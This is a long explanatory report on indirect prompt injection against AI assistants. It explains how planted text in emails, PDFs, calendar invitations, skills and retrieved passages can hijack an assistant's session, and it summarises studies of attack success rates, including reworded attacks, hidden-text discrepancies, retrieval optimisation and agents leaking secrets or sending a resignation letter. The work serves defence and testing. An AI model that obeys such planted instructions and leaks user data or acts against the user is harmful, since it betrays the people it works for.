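# Session takeover of AI assistants through injected documents

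## What a planted document can do to an AI assistant

An AI assistant uses a large language model to read a person's email, files and web pages, so that it can answer questions and carry out tasks. Some of that material comes from strangers, and if a stranger has written an instruction into a document, the assistant may follow it as if its user had asked. This text is a planted instruction, and the file, email or page that contains it is an injected document. Security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection because the attacker never types anything into the assistant and doesn't need an account on it.

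If the attack works, the outsider directs what the assistant does with the user's permissions. This is session takeover, where a session is the period when the assistant acts for one signed-in user. The outsider may get a single file, control over the rest of the conversation, or the user's login.

### How an assistant gathers what it reads

A language model relies on the application around it to collect text, such as the emails in a mailbox, and pass it in. The model writes its reply from that text. Everything the model reads at once is called the context window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists the usual contents as the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, external data, and the messages so far.

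External data reaches the model through retrieval, an automatic search over stored content. Microsoft documents the sequence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. When a user types a request in Word or another application, Copilot searches the emails, chats and documents that the user can open, adds what it finds to the request, and sends the enlarged request to the model. The user then receives the answer, but may not know which emails were added to the request.

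Many assistants also fetch material as they work. Anthropic describes agents that keep only file paths, links and stored queries, and load the contents when a task requires them. They do this with tools, which are functions the model can call by writing a request. The application runs the function and adds the result to the context window, where it influences the next step, and the loop repeats until the task ends. A connector is a tool or set of tools that accesses another service, such as email or file storage. Some assistants can also write programs and run them in an isolated environment called a code sandbox. *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), describes how far OpenAI had extended ChatGPT's sandbox.

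Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a plain chatbot takes one input and returns one output, so a filter at each end covers it. In an AI agent, memory, browsers, code interpreters and file access also each give an attacker another way in or another way to do damage.

Permissions offer limited protection against planted instructions. Microsoft limits Copilot to data that the signed-in user may already open, which stops a curious colleague from using it to read the payroll. But a planted instruction acts through the victim's own session, so the permission check allows access to any file the victim may open.

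### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why a language model can follow instructions planted in a document. The model has no separate channels for instructions and for the material it works on. It receives both as one run of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. In his example, a recruiter uses a system that scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it. The line can work because the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's text reach the model in the same form.

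Developers try to distinguish retrieved text from instructions by wrapping it in delimiters, labeling it as tool output, and warning the model not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these measures as useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how the labels affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the labels that a model uses for the user, tool output, its own reasoning and so on, then trained a small classifier to recover the label from that activity. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When they ran it on a short conversation about gardening, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered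 as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct labels, 83% with the labels removed, and 85% when every line was labelled as user text. The labels made little difference to how the model represented these passages compared with their style. In a further 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where this role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Training still helps. In a smaller test by Ye and colleagues, crude planted commands failed at least 98% of the time on every model but one. The researchers suspect that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks without learning to track where text came from, which would explain why a less familiar attack succeeded far more often on the same models.

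### How far the comparison with SQL injection helps

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Willison coined "prompt injection" in September 2022 because both attacks seemed to have the same cause, which is that trusted and untrusted text are joined and then interpreted as one.

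The comparison with SQL injection is right about the cause but misleading about the remedy, as David C argues. Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database engine separately, so the engine can never interpret the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. He argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that an engineer who expects one will build the wrong system. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he thinks that with a language model they have to assume the confusion will happen and limit the damage it can do.

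The comparison with SQL injection also understates the damage. SQL injection mostly stays within the database, while a planted instruction can reach whatever the application can reach. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) set out this difference in a side-by-side table in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. They also note that a language model, unlike a database, may not do the same thing each time. This matters for testing, because an injected document that fails once may work later even if nothing has changed.

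Vendors broadly accept that prompt injection will probably remain a problem. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which concerns a browser agent, OpenAI wrote that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The best recent results are much better than that might suggest. Willison reported in August 2026 that, in an evaluation Anthropic had commissioned for its coding agent, Claude Code, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of the company's models running with its automatic permission checks. He wanted more independent confirmation, which seems right, because Anthropic paid for the test and its 72 scenarios are a small sample of what people can write.

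A low attack success rate also protects less than it appears to, because an attacker can send many emails. If each of a hundred emails has a 1% chance of working and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since a hundred copies of a bad email may all fail for the same reason, but a patient attacker also revises the email between attempts.

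### From typed prompts to planted ones

In the first prompt injections, users typed the instructions themselves to make a chatbot misbehave. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed how someone outside the conversation could plant the instructions instead, and named this indirect prompt injection. They tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by putting instructions in web pages that the assistant could read from a browser sidebar. They kept the pages on their own computers so that the public wouldn't encounter them. In one demonstration, the assistant chatted with a supposed journalist, got the person's name, and then pressed them to follow a link with the name encoded in it. The planted text specified the goal but not the method. Bing Chat also obeyed planted text of a kind that it blocked when a user typed it.

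Greshake and colleagues showed one assistant fetching new instructions from an attacker's server and another reinfecting itself from stored notes, but only in mock applications they built on GPT-4 with prepared content. Their attacks on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot worked in small examples and much less well inside larger programs. They reported no success rates. They established that the attack was possible in a product people were using, and they described most of its later forms before anyone built them in earnest.

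### The supplier's proposal

In a hypothetical case, an employee in a purchasing department uses an assistant connected to the company's email and file storage. A supplier's proposal arrives by email as a PDF that contains a planted instruction, and the employee asks the assistant to summarise it.

The outsider who sends the document may be the supplier, someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox, or a stranger with a convincing letterhead. The file contains no malicious program, so an ordinary virus scan won't flag it. The planted text might be white on a white page, or in plain view in an appendix that nobody reads.

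**The assistant reads the document.** The application extracts the PDF's text and places it in the context window so that the assistant can write the summary. Extraction usually discards colour and size, so a line invisible to human readers now looks like every other line. The employee may never open the file.

**The assistant follows the planted instruction**, which is to find the prices that rival suppliers have quoted. It searches the employee's files, as it does many times a day, and the employee is allowed to see the results, so the search looks routine in the logs. This is the stage that varies from one attempt to the next.

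**Data leaves.** The outsider gains nothing while the rival prices remain inside the session. To obtain them, the outsider needs an exit route, meaning any path by which data can reach an outsider. The assistant might send the prices in an email, or request a web address that has them written into it. The employee receives a decent summary of the proposal and continues working.

Such attacks have worked in tests. Willison relayed a demonstration from September 2025 in which a PDF with white-on-white text made the agent in Notion, a note-taking and document service, read a client list and send it out through a web search. OpenAI trained a model to attack its browser agent, and that model put an email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the email made the agent send the chief executive a resignation letter.

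Data gets out only if all four stages succeed, so the chance of a leak is the product of each stage's chance of success, given that the earlier stages succeeded. Halving the chance that the assistant obeys halves the chance of a leak. Closing every exit route would reduce that chance to zero, however likely the assistant is to obey, but closing every route is hard.

### Three degrees of session takeover

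In the proposal described above, one document and one request lead to a single theft of data. EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was of this kind, and Willison explains it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. This kind of attack differs from a stolen password in that the outsider never logs in. The security team therefore has no sign-in from an unfamiliar country to notice, and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) makes no difference, because the employee has already passed it. Changing the password afterwards doesn't recover the data. The outsider has only what that one run collected, and needs another injected document to get more.

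In the second degree, the outsider keeps control of the session. The planted instruction stays in the context window and affects later answers, or it makes the assistant check an outside address for new instructions. Greshake and colleagues saw the simpler version in Bing Chat, where an instruction usually stayed in effect for the whole conversation. In the purchasing department, the assistant might finish the summary, then bias its advice on the contract and pass the outsider whatever the employee confided. Unlike someone with the password, who could log in at any hour and open anything in the account, the outsider can do only what the assistant can do, and normally only while that conversation continues. Changing the password does not end this control, because the planted text is still in the conversation.

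The third degree is theft of the login token, the secret that a browser or app sends to prove that a user has signed in. On the web it is usually a cookie. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, describes how a thief can load the cookie into their own browser and act as the user for as long as it stays active. MITRE's *Web Session Cookie* covers the same technique against AI applications. Once the thief has the token, they no longer need the assistant, a document or the victim's presence. This degree is the closest to stealing a password, and in one way it is more useful to the thief, because the token can let them bypass multi-factor checks that the user has already completed. But tokens expire, and a service can cancel them.

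How soon login tokens expire varies widely. Okta, an identity security company, examined data that malware had stolen from 5,871 computers and that criminals gave away in August 2026. Of 561 tokens for Anthropic's services, 164 had not yet expired, compared with 9,213 of 9,829 for Google, whose tokens cover all its services. Okta read the expiry dates but did not report testing the tokens, so some of the unexpired ones may already have stopped working.

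Those thefts came from malware on the victims' machines, as did the hijacked Claude sessions that Paganini (2026) reported the same month in *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions*. These cases show how valuable a stolen token is, but they provide little evidence of how often a document could steal one. The token is usually stored in the browser, outside the context window, so a planted instruction can't reach it without another flaw.

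### The lethal trifecta

A quick test shows whether an assistant is exposed, at least for the first degree. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. An assistant with all three can read a stranger's instruction, collect confidential data and send it away, but removing any one of the capabilities prevents that theft.

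The purchasing assistant meets all three conditions, because it can read the company's private files, it reads a proposal from an untrusted source, and it can send email. The email connector alone would meet them, since an inbox is full of private data and anyone can add to it. A company can easily miss this when it approves connectors one at a time and each is reasonable on its own. Willison worries most about users who mix tools from different makers, because then no vendor can see the combination or fix it.

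Outside communication is usually the easiest of the three to give up, because an assistant that cannot see private data is not much use in an office, and one that reads nothing from outside cannot summarise a proposal. OpenAI restricted outgoing network requests in Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that reached ordinary accounts in June 2026. Willison noted that the company openly acknowledged that planted text can still get in and distort an answer.

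The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it can miss other harms. The agent that resigned on its user's behalf, for example, leaked no secrets. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a wider pair of terms: a source, through which an attacker can influence the system, and a sink, any capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Sending money or deleting a file would count as a sink. Even these terms may be too narrow for the purchasing department's case. A dishonest supplier doesn't need rivals' prices if a planted instruction can get the assistant to recommend the supplier's proposal. This attack can work without private data or a way to send it out, as long as an employee trusts the summary.

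## Listing the documents an outsider can get in front of the assistant

The supplier's proposal reached the purchasing assistant by email, but the same text could have arrived through a shared folder, a calendar invitation or a web page. To secure the assistant, the company needs to list every such route, recording who can put text there and what the user has to do before the assistant reads it.

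### Who can write, and whether the user must act

PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) lists the routes by which an outsider's documents can reach one product, a Microsoft agent that can send email, post in Teams chats and reorganise files. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has a reason to make the list long, but the routes are ordinary features that a customer can check. The table adapts the list to office assistants in general.

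| Entry point | Who can write to it | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded file | Whoever wrote or edited it before the user got it | Upload it |
| Shared drive | Anyone with editing rights, including guests and holders of open links | Ask a question that leads the assistant to the file |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Ask about the mailbox |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone who can send the user one | Ask about the schedule |
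| Team chat | Colleagues, guests and outside contacts | Ask about the conversation or its subject |
| Web page | Anyone who can publish a page or post on one | Ask something that makes the assistant search or browse |
| Support ticket or product review | Any customer | Ask a question that the text seems to answer |
| Record in a connected service | Anyone who can fill in a field there | Ask a question that uses the connector |
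| Skill (a reusable instruction file) | Its author, and anyone who can write to its folder | Install it, or nothing if someone else puts it in the folder |

For most of these routes, the user asks an ordinary question and the assistant finds the outsider's text by itself, which makes the attack zero-click. With a scheduled task, the user doesn't even have to ask a question. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* notes that Copilot Cowork can run a saved request repeatedly with nobody watching.

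Calendar invitations are easy to forget because people think of them as appointments, not documents. Google's Gemini assistant reads event titles, descriptions, times and attendees to answer questions about the user's schedule. Miggo Security planted an instruction in an event's description. According to TechRepublic's *Google Gemini Flaw Let Attackers Access Private Calendar Data*, the text did nothing until the user asked a question such as whether they were free on a certain day, and the user never had to click on the invitation. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* reported in January 2026 that the flaw had already been mitigated.

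An injected support ticket can affect more people than an injected email. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) consider chatbots whose knowledge base takes in reviews, tickets and indexed web pages. One injected document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. Filtering what users type doesn't help, because the planted instruction isn't in the user's message. Ahmed and colleagues assume that attackers can add documents to the knowledge base and do not demonstrate it on a live service, but any customer who can file a ticket has this access.

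### Skills, which users want the assistant to obey

A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular job, such as summarising spreadsheets. When an agent uses the skill, it loads the main file, SKILL.md, into its context window, and it may also run scripts from the folder. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) therefore distinguishes malicious code in a skill from malicious instructions in its text. An attacker gains an advantage by putting instructions in a skill instead of an email, because the user installs a skill for the assistant to follow, while the assistant should treat an email only as material to work on.

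The number of skills has grown quickly. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites one crawl of a marketplace that found 15,082 skills, a second crawl of it a month later that found 73,193, and a study that had counted 238,180 unique skills across several sources by March 2026. Skill authors don't declare most of what a skill enables an agent to do in a form users could inspect before installing it. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) mentions reports that up to 47% of the skills on ClawHub, a public hub, behave maliciously or have security problems. That figure is hard to use because it doesn't separate malicious skills from carelessly written ones.

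People other than a skill's author may be able to change it. Copilot Cowork automatically loads skills from a folder in the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage. PromptArmor warns that anyone who can write to that OneDrive, including an intruder on a laptop that syncs with it, can add instructions for every later session. PromptArmor also used a poisoned skill to make the agent leak files. Software can write to the folder too, since Microsoft offers an experimental setting in the package manager APM that copies skills there. The process differs in PowerPoint, where Microsoft's *Use custom skills with Copilot in PowerPoint* tells users who add a skill in OneDrive to select Refresh so that Copilot recognises it.

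### Planted instructions in uploaded files

An uploaded file is the most direct route, because many services place its text straight into the context window. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, tested this route on seven services: ChatGPT 4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity, Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi. They planted one instruction, with no hidden formatting, in the middle of an otherwise harmless Word document. They then uploaded it through each service's website and made a generic request, such as for a summary.

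The test used four versions of the instruction. The first told the assistant to refuse the task, the second to reply with an unrelated sentence, the third to send the user to a website, and the fourth to describe the document as worthless. Grok, DeepSeek and Kimi followed all four. Gemini followed the third and fourth, Perplexity followed only the fourth, and ChatGPT and Claude followed none. In total, the instructions worked in 15 of the 28 combinations of service and version. The fourth version worked on the most services, five of the seven, perhaps because the assistant could obey it and still produce a summary. In an extra test, Grok took a password that the user had typed earlier and wrote it into a link.

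Lian and colleagues report one result for each combination and don't say how many times they tried it, although they saw some services, including Kimi, respond differently to identical tests. They also tested only single requests. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used, so the results are a poor guide to which services are safe today. But the results show that on at least five of the seven services, a stranger's sentence in a plain Word file reached the model and could change its answer.

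### What the reader sees and what the software extracts

An employee who reads a file before uploading it protects the company only if the page shows everything the assistant will receive, and often it doesn't.

A PDF contains instructions for drawing shapes on a page. To extract text for searching, copying and accessibility, software uses separate tables in the file that match those shapes to letters. The PDF standard does not require the extracted text to match what the page shows. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes the common ways to hide text from a reader while leaving it available to software. The text can match the background colour, be stored in the file without being painted, be covered by an image, or lie outside the visible page.

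*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) identifies 25 kinds of discrepancy between what a user sees and what a model reads, and hidden text is only one of them. In some, the file supplies replacement words for visible text. In others, the extractor returns visible words in a different order, or guesses the wrong characters because the font information is incomplete. A filter that looks for invisible text will miss these cases because all the text on the page is visible.

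Liu and Ming tried the 25 discrepancies on seven commercial services, using harmless false claims in place of instructions. Each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them, counting any that changed an answer at least once in ten attempts. Most of those that worked did so in at least eight of the ten attempts. When the researchers removed the discrepancies from the files and repeated the tests 1,260 times, the false claims never appeared.

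The software that prepares the file mattered more than the model. Three Anthropic models of different sizes were vulnerable to the same 15 discrepancies, while GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 through OpenAI's programming interface and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Gemini 3 was vulnerable to 12 through its programming interface. In its web chat, it was vulnerable to none with files of one, 40 or 80 pages, but to 21 with a 120-page file with the altered page at the end. A security team that tested the web chat with only a one-page file would have missed these vulnerabilities. Liu and Ming suspect that the service reads short files as images and switches to cheaper text extraction for long ones.

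Office files have similar problems. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) examined ten widely used extraction programs and found 19 kinds of content that a person can't see in the normal view but at least one program read, such as speaker notes, hidden rows and text beyond the edge of a slide. Li also found 12 visible kinds, such as footers and footnotes, that at least one program dropped. A company can't simply block files with hidden content, because many ordinary files contain it. In a sample from government documents and open-data portals, 71% of presentations had speaker notes and 7% of Word documents had hidden text.

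Li's attacks contained no planted instructions. In one, a spreadsheet cell stores 1,000,000 but is formatted to display $1,000, and the assistant reports the larger number. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot each did so in all ten attempts in October 2026. A dishonest supplier could use the same trick to make the purchasing assistant compare a different price from the one the employee sees.

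These discrepancies also affect where a company should inspect its files. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) notes that turning a PDF into plain text discards the colours, positions and drawing settings that would reveal a hidden passage. PromptGuard, a classifier that looks for planted instructions, missed many of the injected files when given only the extracted text. The test PDFs were generated for the study, so the result may not carry over to real ones, but it is a good reason to keep the original file.

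### Howard's quiz experiment

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) tested whether hidden text could change the task an assistant carries out. He made two identical-looking versions of an algebra quiz, each with five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second version also had text that software could extract but a reader couldn't see. This hidden text included a sixth problem, a request that the AI identify itself, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and a phrase from *The Shining* for the AI to repeat. In fresh sessions, he asked Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for a complete worked answer sheet to each version.

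Both assistants solved the five visible problems and the challenge in both versions. With the second version, both also correctly solved the sixth problem. Claude wrote that this problem was not on the printed page and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated "embedded AI-directed notes" as content, not as instructions, but still solved the problem. Neither repeated the phrase, complied with the signature request or visibly identified itself.

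In the experiment, hidden text reached both assistants, and recognising it did not stop them from acting on it. They ignored the requests that looked like commands to an AI but accepted the one that looked like part of the quiz. This weakness is plausibly general, because an attacker can often phrase a request as a natural part of the user's task. But Howard ran each assistant only once on each version, so the four answer sheets can't establish a failure rate, and he did not control how either assistant processed the PDF. The experiment also did not demonstrate a session takeover, since the extra work was harmless, both assistants disclosed that the problem was hidden, and the request for a complete answer sheet arguably covered it.

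### How retrieval selects passages

An outsider's email or shared file usually has to be found before the assistant reads it. Many assistants search by meaning, in four steps:

1. The search software splits each document into passages, usually before anyone asks a question.
2. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages about similar things get similar vectors.
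3. When the user asks a question, the same model converts it into a vector too, and the software measures how similar each passage is to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖), where q is the question's vector and p the passage's. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is higher when the vectors point in closer directions.
4. The software ranks the passages by similarity and adds the top few to the context window.

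None of these steps depends on who wrote the passage. Suppose an employee asks, "When do we have to pay this supplier?" and the software selects the top three passages. The scores here are invented.

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Selected without the planted passage | Selected with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment clause in the contract | 0.82 | Yes | Yes |
| Planted passage about payment dates | 0.79 | – | Yes |
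| Finance department's payment guide | 0.77 | Yes | Yes |
| Amendment that shortens the deadline | 0.74 | Yes | No |
| Newsletter item about invoices | 0.58 | No | No |

The planted passage only has to score above 0.74, the lowest score in the original top three, to displace the amendment. Without the amendment, the assistant may give the employee the wrong deadline even if it ignores the planted instruction. If the passage had scored 0.31, the assistant would never have read it.

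### Whether planted text is retrieved in practice

Many studies of prompt injection don't test whether the assistant would retrieve the planted text. They place it directly in the context window or have the user ask for the latest email. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search would find such text when people asked natural questions. They used 11 collections from BEIR, a set of standard search benchmarks, with 26,000 to 8.8 million documents each. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added one malicious text and checked whether it appeared in the top five results.

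A planted instruction was never retrieved on its own. The researchers then used an automated search to find a few words to put in front of the instruction so that it scored as more similar to the chosen question. With five to ten tokens of added text, it was retrieved almost every time on seven of the collections. MS MARCO and ArguAna were harder, but about 15 tokens typically worked more than 80% of the time. Copying the user's question in front of the instruction worked less often, and only about 20% of the time on ArguAna. On one collection of financial questions, the optimised text also succeeded nearly every time with all eight embedding models they tried. Finding the added words cost as little as $0.21 per question.

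The size of the collection made no visible difference. Success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the question, as in the example above, where the planted passage had to score above 0.74. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document scored 0.75 on average when the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 when it failed. The attack is therefore easier on subjects where the company has little relevant material.

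Chang and colleagues also tested an email agent on real messages from Enron, the collapsed energy company. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to generate ten questions on common subjects from one user's messages, and planted one email for each question. The optimised emails nearly always reached the top five. A single agent using GPT-4o ran the planted program in only 2–4% of attempts, but a team of agents using the same model ran it and sent out the user's server login keys in up to 80%.

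The result for unoptimised text applies only to a bare instruction unrelated to the user's question. A supplier's proposal is mostly about prices and delivery dates, so a search on those subjects could easily find it without any optimisation. EchoLeak's email was written to match many likely questions so that searches would find it.

The optimised text has limits too. The attacker chose a question in advance and needed access to the embedding model, or a good guess at which one the target used. Text optimised for one small Qwen model succeeded only 10% of the time on OpenAI's, although text optimised for OpenAI's averaged 74% across the models tested. The researchers did not test systems that combine this search with keyword search or use a second model to re-rank the results, and either might block the attack. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) used questions that the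 attacker had not seen, counted a success if any malicious document reached the top 20, and found that resistance varied substantially between search models and collections. It would still be reckless for a company to leave email off the list because the search might not find an attacker's message.

### What a complete inventory contains

The inventory should have a row for each route into each version of the product, because the website and the API may process the same file differently. Each row should record who can write the document, what the user must do for the assistant to read it, which software extracts the text, which hidden parts of the file that software reads, and whose questions can retrieve the extracted text. For the supplier's proposal, the row would show that anyone with the purchasing email address can send a PDF, that the assistant may read it when the employee asks about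 the mailbox, and that the PDF's text layer may include text that isn't visible on the page.

Companies tend to miss outside documents that have moved into internal systems. If an employee saves an outsider's proposal to a shared drive, colleagues' assistants can retrieve it, and it looks like an internal file. The same happens when an assistant summarises a customer's ticket and posts the summary in a team chat. Old guest accounts and open sharing links are also easy to overlook, as are fields that people rarely think of as documents, such as event descriptions, file comments and customer records in a connected service. If the assistant loads skills from a folder, the inventory should name every person and program that can write to that folder.

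The company can check the list with harmless marker words, much as Liu, Ming and Li did. A tester puts a different nonsense word in each place, such as the speaker notes, an event description and the last page of a long PDF, and then looks for those words in the extracted text. If the vendor doesn't show that text, the tester can ask the assistant about the file. Any word that comes back proves that the route is open, but a missing word doesn't prove that it's closed, because the assistant may have read the word without mentioning it. The company also needs to repeat the test when the vendor updates the product. Liu and Ming found that GPT-5.5 was vulnerable to 18 of their 25 discrepancies, compared with 21 for GPT-5.4, but an update could also add vulnerabilities.

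## Measuring how often the assistant obeys a planted instruction

The inventory shows where an outsider's text can enter, but not how often the assistant will obey instructions in that text. A company can measure this by planting its own harmless instructions and counting how often the assistant obeys them. The result depends heavily on the wording of the instructions and on the software around the model. In one study, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, leaked a secret in 0% of trials with some wordings and 100% with others.

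### Designing a fair test

The tester first needs a secret that is harmless to leak. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an agent a fake token that unlocked nothing, and tools that recorded each call without sending it. For the purchasing assistant, the tester could fill a test account with invented quotes from rival suppliers and connect it to a dummy mailbox. An odd price such as £48,317.26 is easy to search for afterwards and unlikely to appear by chance.

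The tasks should be ones employees actually ask for, in the product they use. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most earlier benchmarks ran a model inside a program written by the researchers, so the failures might come from that program. Its own experiments ran real agent platforms and simulated only the Google services. Each task started in a fresh copy of the system, so an instruction left in memory by one trial could not affect the next.

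Every injected document also needs a clean version for comparison. Rahman and Kim counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret with the clean page and leaked it with the injected one. Without that comparison, a tester could blame planted text for an ordinary mistake. As an indication of how common such mistakes are, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra leaked data in 4.3% of tests in simulated workplaces that OpenAI made difficult with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions.

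The tester should decide what counts as success before starting, preferably in terms a program can check. Rahman and Kim counted a leak if the secret appeared in the agent's reply or in a call to any address except the trusted one. Niu and colleagues searched nine places, including replies, outgoing messages, memory and the system log. Checking only the reply isn't enough, because an assistant can email the prices to an outsider and then give the employee a normal summary. A search for the exact secret can also miss one that the assistant has put in another form.

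A simple yes or no loses information about attempts that partly worked. It also hides the cost of caution, since an assistant that refuses to open attachments would have a perfect security record and be useless. For the supplier's proposal, the tester could record outcomes like these:

| What the assistant did | Planted instruction | Employee's task |
|---|---|---|
| Summarised the proposal and ignored the instruction | Failed | Completed |
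| Refused to read the proposal | Failed | Not completed |
| Searched for rival prices but sent nothing | Partly succeeded | Check the summary |
| Sent one of five prices | Partly succeeded | Check the summary |
| Sent all five and gave a normal summary | Succeeded | Completed |

Reporting only the attack success rate can make a system with worse leaks look safer. Niu and colleagues ran 146 tasks in which credentials might leak during ordinary work, and gave more weight to serious leaks, such as a database password. Claude Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 8.2% on OpenClaw, an agent that runs continuously on the user's computer, and 17.1% on SeClaw, a variant with added defences. But the leaks were worse on OpenClaw, where the average security score, with 1 meaning that nothing leaked, was 0.67, compared with 0.94 on SeClaw.

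Finally, the tester has to repeat each trial, because a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed. Rahman and Kim ran the same GPT-4o test twice and recorded 64 leaks in 160 trials (40%) the first time and 51 (32%) the second. They call this a swing of about 13 points, but 13 is the difference in the number of leaks. The rates differ by 8 points, which is still a large difference for two runs of the same test.

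### What rewording did to a model that had resisted everything

In Rahman and Kim's experiments, the agent read a web page, took one action and stopped. It held a secret token and had a rule against disclosing it or sending it anywhere except one trusted address. The attacker controlled only the page.

The researchers wrote ten classes of planted instruction and tried each class 20 times on each of three models. The classes were a direct order, text hidden in the page's code, a poisoned search result, a false policy in a footer, an attack split into steps, a claim that a newer policy applied, false tool output, encoded text, social pressure, and an attempt to steer the agent's choice of tool.

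| Class | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Claim that a newer policy applied | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack split into steps | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Steering the choice of tool | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Each of the other six | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **All ten** | **19.5%** | **10.0%** | **0.0%** |

GPT-4o mini's average failure rate of 10.0% hides a large difference between attack classes. The model resisted nine classes completely and failed every time on the tenth, so an attacker would need only the tenth.

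Rahman and Kim then kept the goal the same and changed how the page presented it. Some versions made the secret look like a technical detail that the task required, while others made the outside address resemble the trusted one. Across eight versions, including a plain one for comparison, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40.0% of trials overall and in every trial of two versions. GPT-4o mini leaked it in 62.5% of trials. One version that always worked on GPT-4o never worked on GPT-4o mini. Rewording also raised the leak rate on three of four small open models, with the largest increase on Gemma 2, from 22.0% to 86.2%. Mistral 7B barely changed, from 26.0% to 27.5%.

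GPT-4o mini's result on the plain version is hard to reconcile with the rest. The model never leaked, although it had leaked every time on the tool-steering class that this version was supposed to represent. The researchers don't explain the difference. A change in wording between the two tests may have caused it, which would fit their argument but also make the baseline less reliable.

To test how much the exact wording mattered, Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of each of the two strongest versions and tried each paraphrase ten times on GPT-4o. Paraphrases of the first version succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, with a mean of 52%, and those of the second between 0% and 70%, with a mean of 14%. An attacker can try several wordings and needs only one to work. For the first version, they calculated a 52% chance of success with one randomly chosen wording, 82% with two and 96%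 with three. These figures are based on only five wordings of a version they already knew to be strong.

Thirteen pages built around new pretexts produced no leaks in 130 trials. When the researchers instead changed one detail in a page that already worked, some of the altered versions still succeeded, up to 60% of the time. A tester who finds a working attack should therefore keep it and try variations after the vendor releases a fix, because similar pages may still work even if the original is blocked.

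The agent's confidentiality rule made little difference. GPT-4o leaked the token in 31.9% of reworded trials with the rule and 38.1% without it, a gap small enough to be chance. A longer rule, which listed specific forbidden actions and banned transmitting the token "in any form", cut the rate from 31.9% to 0% in 120 trials. With the same list but without those three words, the rate was 48.8% in 80 trials. This shows that the protection depended on a single phrase, so a company that adopts the broad rule should test it on its own assistant and again after every edit. The narrower rule wasn't necessarily worse than the original one, since the numbers of trials differ and rates varied between identical runs.

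When Rahman and Kim put the same pages on public websites and asked the ChatGPT product to summarise them, they saw no leaks in 48 valid trials. They can't tell whether the product used a different model, a filter or stricter instructions. They looked only for the secret in the reply and connected no outside services, so the test covered the easiest kind of leak to block. For a company that uses the finished product, these trials are still more relevant than the rates for the bare model.

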